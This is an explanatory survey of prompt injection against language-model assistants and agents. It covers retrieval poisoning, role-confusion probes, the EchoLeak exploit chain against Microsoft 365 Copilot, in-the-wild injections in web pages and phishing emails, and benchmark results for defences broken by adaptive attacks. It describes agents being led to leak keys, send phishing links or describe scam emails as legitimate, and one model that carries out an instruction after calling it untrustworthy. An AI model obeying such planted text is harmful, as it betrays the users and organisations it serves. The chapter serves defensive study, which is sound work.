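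Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the customer's name separately from the command, so a name that happens to look like a command does no harm. A language model has no such separate channel. Software inserts markers where the developer's instructions, the documents and the user's message begin, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence. With them, the handbook assistant's input becomes

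m₁ + i + m₂ + D_k + m₃ + q

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ mark the developer's instructions i, the documents D_k and the question q. Training teaches the model that text after m₂ should inform the answer without giving orders, but nothing in the usual design enforces this.

Zverev and colleagues devised a score for how well a model has learned the distinction. They take a small extra task with a recognisable answer and put it first in the instruction, then in the data the model is supposed to process. The score is

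separation = (tasks done as instructions but not as data) / (tasks done as instructions)

If a model does 1,000 of the tasks when they are in the instruction and still does 400 of those when they are in the data, its score is 0.6, where 1 is perfect separation. The score leaves out tasks the model can't do, so a weak model doesn't look safe just because it fails them. The test set has 9,160 pairs.

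*ASIDE* (2025) used this score to test a change in model design. Normally, a word starts out as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the user or from a web page. *ASIDE* rotates the numbers for each word of a document, which marks the word as data. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even after standard training with no special safety examples. This suggests that ordinary models have trouble partly because they get only a weak signal about where each word came from.

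### Style can outweigh the label

A model may obey instructions in a web page because it fails to represent where the text came from, or it may represent the source correctly and obey anyway. To investigate, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five markers (developer, user, the model's reasoning, the model's reply and tool output) and trained a probe to identify the marker from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

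Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% that it was reasoning. This figure was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's message. In the last case, the probe gave a 2% probability that the same text came from the user. The probe was responding to the text's style, even though it had learned to detect markers.

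Indirect injection is usually text that is written in a user's style but arrives as tool output. In the tested models, the probe gave such text at most a 20% probability of being tool output, although the marker alone would put that probability close to 100%.

To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. The plain instruction worked 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b (26%). Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In a related test with harmful requests, removing the imitation's style but keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments in the model's style worked nearly as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the models were probably not weighing the arguments.

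The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style matters, but weaker evidence that the role confusion measured by the probe explains why, since rewriting can also change other things, such as how forceful a text is. Ye and colleagues also grouped 1,000 ordinary injection attempts by how much role confusion the probe measured before the model wrote anything. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least confusion to 70% in the group with the most. This is a strong correlation, but it doesn't establish that role confusion causes injections to succeed.

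Role probes looked weaker in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), which adapted them to a Qwen and a Gemma model and found AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. This was not a strict replication, because it measured how much the planted text registered as the developer's instructions and placed that text in a user's message instead of a tool result. Role confusion probably partly explains why injections work, but a probe for it can miss many of them.

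The instruction's influence also doesn't seem to be confined to one place. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) edited a Qwen model's internal activity at a single position in the text to weaken injected instructions. In 96 runs, the attack succeeded 31.3% of the time with the edit at layer 20 and 54.2% with it at layer 24. The difference came mostly from runs in which the agent had already taken several steps. Applying the layer 24 edit to the whole tool output lowered the success rate to 32.3%. The model may be drawing on the tool output again between those layers, though the experiment did not identify the components responsible.

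### The instruction has to be retrieved

All of these experiments place the instruction directly in the model's input. In a real RAG system, the text containing the instruction must first outrank genuine documents to be retrieved. For example, an instruction to forward someone's messages has little in common with a question about parental leave, so a retriever is unlikely to return it.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (January 2026) tested how well retrieval keeps out planted instructions. They used eleven public corpora with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, took 100 questions from each, and planted one document per question. Documents with an ordinary injected instruction never reached the top five results in any corpus. When the researchers added a short piece of text tuned to the question, the planted document reached the top five nearly every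 time in most corpora. In the two harder corpora, MS MARCO and ArguAna, a somewhat longer addition still typically succeeded more than 80% of the time.

A planted document p makes the top five for a question q when

sim(q, p) > sim(q, d₅)

where sim is the similarity of the embeddings and d₅ is the fifth-best genuine document. The right-hand side therefore measures the competition. It averaged about 0.64 in a medical corpus where the attack always worked. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and was as high as 0.82 where it failed. The number of documents made no visible difference, as in Zou and colleagues' tests of false claims. A corpus with many good answers to the same question is harder to attack than one that is merely large.

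The attacker needed to anticipate the question and query the retriever's embedding model, but did not need to see the corpus. At commercial prices, that could cost as little as $0.21 per question. Guessing the wrong embedding model could make the attack much less effective, with a success rate as low as 10% for one pairing. Chang and colleagues think an attacker probably needs some knowledge of the system or a good guess.

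Retrieving a planted email also doesn't guarantee that the model will obey the instructions in it. The researchers built email assistants on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, gave them a real archive of company emails, and asked ten ordinary questions about it, five times each. The next table gives the results for the strongest version of their attack, in which the planted email was retrieved at least 98% of the time.

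| What the planted email tried to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Steal login keys by running a program, single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Steal login keys by running a program, team of agents | 80% | 36% |

GPT-4o almost never ran the harmful program when it worked alone, but usually did when it worked as a team of agents with separate jobs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code receives it from another agent and never sees the email it came from. If so, the system as a whole loses information about the source. However, they also changed the planted text for the team, so the two rows differ in more than the number of agents. Both models date from 2024.

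Three simple countermeasures did little. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered retrieval of the planted documents by less than ten points in most corpora, and the attack regained its full effect once the attacker accounted for rewording. A filter for unpredictable text detected them at first but failed after the attacker adjusted to it. Masking random words had almost no effect. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or that re-rank the results with a second model, and they acknowledge that either might help.

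### Long documents and the position of the instruction

An instruction in a pasted file or the latest email can reach the model without ranking highly in a search. Its success then depends on whether a single sentence among thousands of words still affects the model's output.

Small models, at least, often obey instructions hidden in long documents. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, hid instructions in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They built 100 artificial cases for each of four tasks and counted how often the model did what the attacker wanted, such as rating a paper highly or adding a link to an email summary. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. In the last column, the instruction claimed to come from someone in authority.

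| Task | No instruction | Plain instruction | Instruction claiming authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Screening a CV | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Summarising email | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| Reviewing code | 13% | 34% | 87% |

The first column matters because the model sometimes did what the attacker wanted without any instruction. For example, it approved 13% of the code changes. Claiming authority had a large effect, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model can treat text as having a particular role because it sounds like that role.

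In code review, the attack succeeded more often with the instruction at the end (87%) than at the front (53%). With 100 cases, that gap is far larger than the sampling error. It matches Hadeliya and colleagues' finding that two of their agents performed worse when long padding came between the task and the end of the input. But the code review result comes from one model and one task, and Liu and colleagues found that attacks could work from the beginning, middle or end.

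The effect of length is less clear. Liu and colleagues argue that short tests make defences look better than they are, but their tasks differ from the short tests in several ways. *MINE* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it provides 694 cases in both a short and a long version. The long versions expand short passages to about 4,000 words while keeping the question and the sentence that answers it.

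### EchoLeak

Reports from outside the laboratory can describe a flaw demonstrated by researchers, a discovered attempt at an attack, or harm to a real victim. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the best-known case, was a demonstrated flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats.

Itay Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described how researchers at the security company Aim Security built the attack. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. The rest depended on a series of misplaced assumptions about which text and which services to trust:

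1. Copilot searched email from outsiders along with the company's own files. The researchers' email was long and touched on many workplace subjects, so ordinary questions could retrieve part of it.
2. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions. The email got past it because it read like a message to the human recipient.
3. The model followed the outsider's instruction and applied it to confidential material from inside the company. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation".
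4. A filter was supposed to remove external links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing one. The answer could therefore contain a web address with confidential text inside it.
5. The employee's browser tried to load that address automatically, as it would an image. A security policy limited the sites it could contact, but the approved list included a Microsoft service that would pass the request on to the attacker's server.

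The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email, and didn't have to open it or click on anything. The answer didn't cite the email, so the employee had little chance of noticing.

The last two steps are failures of conventional software. If either safeguard had worked, the model would still have followed the instruction, but the stolen text could not have left automatically by this route.

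According to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim's researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call a "real-world" exploit, worked on a real product, but the people who used it were researchers. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records, so its statement is more informative than a similar one about software running on customers' machines, though outsiders can't check it.

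*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of the same type in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. It also began with an email and could steal information from the inbox, but the user had to click a link. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post with the same title as Ravia's, writes that similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. He attributes the danger to combining private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out.

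### Attempts on the open web

For a planted instruction to harm someone, an AI system must read it, obey it and be able to do damage. The expected number of harmful cases is roughly

N × P(read) × P(obeyed, if read) × P(damage, if obeyed)

where N is the number of planted instructions. Searches of the web estimate part of N and say almost nothing about the other terms.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Software first looked for phrases familiar from prompt injections, which mostly turned up articles about the subject. Google's Gemini models then judged whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. The real cases included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number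 tried to steal data, and some tried to make an agent delete a user's files. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be 32 pages or 3,200. The archive also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and the search would miss an instruction worded as subtly as EchoLeak's.

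A month earlier, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, had given a more alarming account. Its report *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) concludes that attackers are actively using the technique and describes twelve cases. One page was designed to make an agent send $5,000 to the attacker's account, another to make it buy running shoes, and a third to make it print the word "cabbage" five million times. The case that appears most serious, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed ad-checking system.

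The two reports disagree less than their tone suggests. Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's aim, so a page with instructions to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent has obeyed them. The most common aim it found was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't give the total behind these shares. They are within a tenth of a point of 6, 3 and 2 out of 21, so the sample could be that small, although larger ones would fit too. The shares also describe only what Palo Alto's own systems detected, which may not be representative of the web.

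Other security companies have found similar pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten that Forcepoint reported in April 2026, with aims including fraud and the theft of access keys. The magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by Zscaler, one a payment scam disguised as software documentation and the other an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search rankings, evidently as another way around the obstacle that Chang and colleagues studied.

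### Hidden instructions in phishing emails

Email gives attackers a more direct route, since an assistant that summarises an inbox will read whatever arrives. The security company Barracuda warned about malicious prompts in emails in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025). *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, reported by Barracuda on 7 October 2026, that targeted the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant with the same message. The visible part carried a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen login details or malicious software if opened. The hidden part could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so that someone who had ignored the message might go back and open it.

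Barracuda's real-world examples also include an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add an urgent task to its summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. The AI system doesn't need to be able to send money, because the employee would make the transfer.

Attackers actually wrote these emails, so they are stronger evidence of intent than a laboratory test. But Mascellino's account includes no case in which an assistant passed on the false message or an employee lost money because of it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and searches of Common Crawl like Google's can't measure that, because Common Crawl doesn't contain private mailboxes.

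## Can models be trained to ignore injected instructions, or can detectors catch them?

Training can teach a model to ignore most injected instructions, and detectors can catch many known ones, but an attacker who adapts to the defence and can try many times still often gets through. In October 2025, researchers broke twelve published defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests. Several newer defences hold up better, but their designers ran most of the tests against adaptive attacks. In some settings, some commercial models now resist almost all attacks when the attacker has only one try, but they do much worse when the attacker is stronger or can keep trying.

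### Marking retrieved text as data

The simplest defences change only the model's input. In spotlighting, software marks the retrieved text, for instance with special delimiters, and tells the model to treat anything inside the marks as material to read. Nasr and colleagues describe a version that marks the trusted text instead. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the documents, so the last thing the handbook assistant reads is the employee's question about parental leave.

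Both methods rely on the model to decide whether to follow a piece of text, and it may treat text as a request because of its style even when the label is right. *MINE* (November 2026) tested them on Llama-3.1-70B with five fixed kinds of attack. Injected instructions succeeded 70.5% of the time with no defence, 56.6% with spotlighting and 29.4% with sandwiching. Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of one kind of attack, from 96.7% to 96.5%.

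Warnings can also lose their effect in long inputs. When the prompt included a reminder not to follow instructions in the data, attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time in short texts and 81.4% in texts averaging 4,032 words. With no defence, the rate in the long texts was 75.5%.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by their source and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. OpenAI researchers proposed such an instruction hierarchy in 2024. It puts the system prompt first, followed by the developer, the user and the output of tools, which includes retrieved documents.

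However, many injected instructions don't openly conflict with other instructions. An assistant could answer the question about parental leave and also forward a message to an outsider. The model therefore has to learn that a retrieved page has no authority to override tasks or add new ones.

SecAlign and its successor Meta SecAlign train this more directly, with pairs of replies to the same input. The input x contains the user's task and a document with a planted instruction. One reply, y₁, does the user's task, and the other, y₂, obeys the planted instruction. A common method for learning from such pairs, direct preference optimisation, minimises

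L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability from a copy made before this training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y₁ becomes more likely relative to y₂. The model therefore learns to do the user's task and leave the planted one alone, whereas a model that learned only to refuse would be useless whenever someone tampered with a document.

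The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time. But if the training examples cover only a few ways of presenting an injected instruction, a model trained this way may learn to recognise those and miss others.

### Detecting instructions in documents

A detector checks each passage before the main model reads it. Most detectors are small classifiers trained on known injections. They resemble the guard models that screen for harmful content, but they look for text meant to control the main model.

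Injected instructions are hard to detect because ordinary documents are also full of instructions. An employee handbook, for example, tells staff to submit expense claims by a certain date, and a detector that removed every such sentence would delete much of the handbook. A detector that looks only for suspicious wording will miss an injected instruction that reads like company policy.

Other detectors test how a passage affects a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel gives the passage to a separate model and asks it to repeat a secret word. If the model fails to do so, it presumably followed something in the passage instead. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the instructions for those actions probably came from the documents.

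### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The table gives the results for the ten that deal with prompt injection and omits the two that deal only with jailbreaks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the input | over 95% |
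| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from marked data | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or suspicious | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or suspicious | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
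| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a passage disrupts a trivial job | succeeded in every trial |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. One reason these rates are so low is that many designers build their defences using known attacks like those in the fixed tests. Nasr and colleagues observe that a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to defeat.

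People were even better attackers than software. More than 500 people took part in an online contest, and together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for an automated search.

These rates don't predict what would happen to a real company, because the attackers could try repeatedly and some saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing an employee would not see. The tests also used different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is better than the others. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but a company can't rely on any of these ten to stop an attacker with time and skill.

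Earlier in the year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and bypassed each one more than half the time.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) found the same pattern in a smaller comparison, though with a smaller increase. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. Meta SecAlign did far better here than in Nasr and colleagues' test, with attack success rates of 12.5% and 5.0% on two models, averaged over six attack methods that included weak ones. The same six methods succeeded only 32.1% and 14.2% of the time against the models with no defence, so much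 of the apparent robustness probably comes from weaker attacks.

### Newer defences and who tested them

Four papers published since October 2025 propose defences and include adaptive tests of them. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes IntentGuard, and He and colleagues propose RETA. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a training method of the same name, and *MINE* describes a filter of the same name.

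| Defence and model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Where the adaptive attacks came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentGuard, Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 9.2% | Published method, adapted by IntentGuard's designers |
| RETA, Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 2.92% | Six published methods, run by RETA's designers |
| RETA, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 3.75% | Six published methods, run by RETA's designers |
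| CoER, Qwen3.5-9B | 41.3% | 0.2% | Attacker trained by CoER's designers |
| CoER, Qwen3.5-9B | 37.4% | 14.1% | Another group's benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as attacker |
| MINE, Llama-3.1-70B, short texts | 90.2% | 4.8% | MINE's designers |
| MINE, Llama-3.1-70B, long texts | 98.9% | 23.2% | MINE's designers |

All four defences reduced attack success considerably. But designers have little incentive to find an attack that defeats their own defence, and the two CoER rows show how much the results depend on the choice of attacker.

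### Asking where an action came from

IntentGuard is for models that reason in writing before they answer. It makes the model list the instructions it intends to follow at the start of its reasoning, and again at the end in case they have changed. Software then searches the input for each listed instruction. If the words match a passage in a retrieved document, the software either asks the user to confirm or blanks out the passage and runs the model again. The handbook's sentence about submitting claims would be flagged only if the assistant was about to submit one.

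In tests without attacks, IntentGuard raised no false alarms, and it reduced the share of tasks completed in only one of four settings (from 84% to 81%). Its main weakness is that a model can follow an instruction without listing it. When Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B under adaptive attack, the model listed and carried out 19.3% of the instructions, and carried out another 10.9% without listing them. More than a third of the instructions it followed (10.9 / 30.2) were missing from the list. These figures include the user's own instructions, so many of the omissions were harmless.

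Some users also want the model to follow instructions in a document, such as when they ask it to work through the to-do list in an email. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark that email as trusted.

RETA trains the model to make a similar check itself. Before each action, the model reasons about whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the action follows from the user's request alone. An attacker can reword a planted instruction but can't change the user's request, so that request is a more stable basis for the decision than the document's wording.

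He and colleagues generated the training attacks with a second model. They rewarded it for attacks that worked and for strategies unlike those it had already used, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one approach. They then rewarded the defending model for resisting the attack, completing the user's task and reasoning properly. Against the hardest of the six attack methods, a model trained only on fixed attacks failed in 20 of 40 cases. Training on the generated attacks reduced this to seven, and the full method reduced it to three.

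RETA's averages are based on small numbers. Six methods on 40 cases make 240 tests per model, so 2.92% is seven successful attacks and 3.75% is nine. Meta SecAlign allowed 30 and 12. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two defences differ by only three successful attacks, which could easily be chance.

In some of RETA's remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out, much as some reasoning models detect a harmful request and comply anyway. In others, it rejected information that the user's task required. For example, an assistant asked to email the contact named on a handbook page has to take the address from that page. On Qwen3-4B under adaptive attack, RETA completed 55.8% of users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign and 57.5% with no defence.

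### Training against an attacker that also learns

In RETA's training, the attacker practises on a frozen model. CoER trains both sides together, so each has to respond to the other's improvements. It also brings back earlier versions of both, which keeps the defender from forgetting how to resist old attacks. The defender's reward for each task is

- +1 if it completes the task and resists the attack
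- −0.2 if it resists the attack but doesn't complete the task
- −1 if the attack succeeds, even if it also completes the task

These values discourage a model from avoiding attacks by giving up on the task. Suppose the model completes the task unless an attack succeeds, which happens with probability c. It then earns 1 − 2c on average by attempting the task, which is better than the −0.2 for giving up as long as c is below 60%.

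After this contest, the trained attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The defender then learns from 5,760 examples in which the stronger models completed the task safely.

Most of the improvement in CoER's own test came from the final stage. The contest lowered attack success from 41.3% to 25.8%, and the examples in the final stage then lowered it to 0.2%. On the other group's benchmark, the contest lowered it from 37.4% to 15.8%, but the final stage lowered it only to 14.1%. The final stage may have taught the defender to resist this family of attackers more than injection in general. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers share the defender's base model and that a different kind of attacker might find other weaknesses.

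They also ran the same adaptive test on models without CoER. The attack succeeded 0.84% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.7% of the time against Meta SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter model. Both figures are hard to interpret. The attacker had trained against a different model family from GPT-5.4, and the Meta SecAlign model completed only 13.4% of tasks even without an attack, so it may have been unable to carry out many of the injected tasks.

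OpenAI has used the same idea on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from GPT-5.5 and trained against many defending models at once, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses to train a production model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI included the attacks in GPT-5.6's training.

GPT-5.1, which had learned an instruction hierarchy but had not trained against such an attacker, resisted 5.2% of one hard set of direct attacks, in which the planted text came from the user. GPT-5.6, which had done both, resisted 95.9%. It resisted between just over half and 89% of indirect injections of kinds held out from its training, though scoring errors may have somewhat understated its resistance.

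### Defences that throw away the answer

MINE doesn't look for attacks at all. It splits the retrieved text into short spans and keeps those that are closely related to the question and to one another, on the assumption that an injected instruction will be neither. It chooses the set of spans C that maximises

−½ log(1 − s²) − α × V

where s is the similarity between the question and the average of the spans, V measures how much the spans differ from one another, and α sets how much the differences count. The first term rises steeply with similarity. It is about 0.05 when s is 0.3 and 0.51 when s is 0.8. The software finds an approximate solution, because checking every possible set would take too long.

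Without the second term, keeping the spans most similar to the question left Llama-3.1-70B with an attack success rate of 7.6% on fixed attacks, compared with 0.6% for MINE.

A defence can also lower attack success by removing so much text that the model can no longer answer, so the columns in the next table are best read in pairs. The table comes from MINE's adaptive test on the same model. INDIRECT-PIA is a trained detector that removes suspected instructions.

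| Defence | Short texts: correct answers | Short texts: attack success | Long texts: correct answers | Long texts: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 90.2% | 2.9% | 98.9% |
| Sandwiching | 80.0% | 16.3% | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| MELON | 9.8% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 6.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| MINE | 85.5% | 4.8% | 65.1% | 23.2% |

Attack success alone doesn't show whether a defence leaves an assistant usable. By that measure, INDIRECT-PIA is perfect and MELON beats MINE on long texts, but MELON's users would get correct answers to fewer than one in a hundred questions. An attacker who only wanted to stop the handbook assistant from working could do so by planting an instruction that triggers the defence. MELON's designers built it for agents that use tools. In *MINE*'s separate test of such agents with fixed attacks, MELON kept attack success to 8.5% or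 less, and nearly all of the agents' outputs remained valid.

The success rate of adaptive attacks against MINE rose from 4.8% on short texts to 23.2% on long ones. MINE kept 40 spans from each long text but only five from each short one, which may have made it easier for planted text to survive. Length made almost no difference to the success of fixed attacks, so a test using only those would have missed the problem.

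The questions in this test also suit the method, because each answer comes from a single span. Summarizing the whole handbook for an employee requires text from every part of it, including parts that are barely related. A filter that keeps only a small, closely related selection would probably leave out much of that text.

### Injection rates for commercial models

Developers and outside testers now publish results for particular models, but their tests differ too much for the rates to be ranked. The two results for Claude Fable 5.1 in the table come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of that model's February 2026 system card.

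| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6, scenarios from a public contest | average per attempt | below 4% |
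| Claude Fable 5.1, fixed benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| | 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, trained attacker | average per attempt | 9.26% |
| | 200 | 77.5% (31 of 40 scenarios) |

The setting can affect resistance to injected instructions as much as the choice of model does. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in the coding test, but more than one in six first attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. A company that uses it for both can't assume the coding result applies to graphical interfaces.

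Fable 5.1's worse coding result in September probably reflects a stronger attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios, rather than a decline in Anthropic's models since February. On Gray Swan's external benchmark, Anthropic's models have improved. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on it, and The Decoder reports rates as high as 92% for Opus 4.5's competitors Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

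For GPT-5.6, the attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks had also been used to train the model. The scenarios were new to both, but an attacker with a different style might do better. OpenAI notes that the test left out the protections around the model, which would make a real attack harder. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack people wrote for the original contest, after OpenAI corrected one scoring error. This is weaker evidence because those attacks were fixed and written for older models.

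### From one attempt to a hundred

Low rates per attempt add up. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real results don't follow this formula closely. If attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 were independent, the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

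The main reason is probably that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose that half of all targets never fall and the other half fall 2% of the time. The average rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts, the expected share of targets that have fallen is

½ × (1 − 0.98^100) ≈ 43%

instead of 63%. The same holds for any mixture of easy and hard targets: for a given average rate, differences between targets lower the share that fall after repeated attempts. Most of the early successes come from the easy targets, and further attempts go increasingly to the hard ones.

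An email containing injected instructions that fails against one employee's assistant will probably fail against a colleague's if both use the same model and settings. Sending it to 100 people therefore gives the attacker far fewer than 100 independent chances, but if it works on one assistant, it may work on many.

But attackers can improve their chances by learning from failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that used its earlier failures to revise its next attempt. With the same number of attempts, the second succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with more attempts. The 1% measured on a first attempt could therefore underestimate the risk from the hundredth if the attacker learns.

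An attacker may also be able to practise on a simulation of the target. OpenAI tested this on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation in which to try out messages. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Most of its failed attempts took place in the simulation, where a real system's operator could not have noticed them.

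## Can the system around the model limit the damage?

The system around a model can block many harmful actions even after an injected instruction has changed the model's behavior, but it can't ensure that the model's answers are true. If an assistant has no means of sending email while it reads messages from strangers, nothing in those messages can make it send one. This protection covers only the actions that the software controls, and an assistant with fewer abilities completes fewer of its users' tasks.

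### Assuming the model will be deceived

Trained defences and detectors make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that they can reduce the risk to zero. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully fix the flaw, because models have no built-in separation of instructions from data. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" if an attacker can trick it into misusing its privileges. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". On this view, a company should plan for the worst an attacker could do with the model's tools. If it can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

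*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) agrees that no training can guarantee this separation, but argues that software outside the model can guarantee that a forbidden action never runs, as long as every action has to pass through that software. This is compatible with the position of David C, who also recommends safeguards in ordinary code and expects more from them than from attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

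David C endorses the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of a related result. If, by the time the model first reads untrusted text, software has permanently removed every tool that an injected instruction could use to leak data, then injected instructions can't cause a leak through those tools. The theorem assumes that each injection asks for a single tool call, and it doesn't cover harm other than leaks, such as deleted files.

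### Ordinary limits and six design patterns

The simplest limits come from conventional security. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend giving an assistant at most the access rights of the person using it, and fewer where possible. The handbook assistant then can't look up a colleague's salary for an employee who isn't allowed to see it. But an attacker can still reach everything the employee can read, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that narrow rights don't prevent actions that are permitted but harmful.

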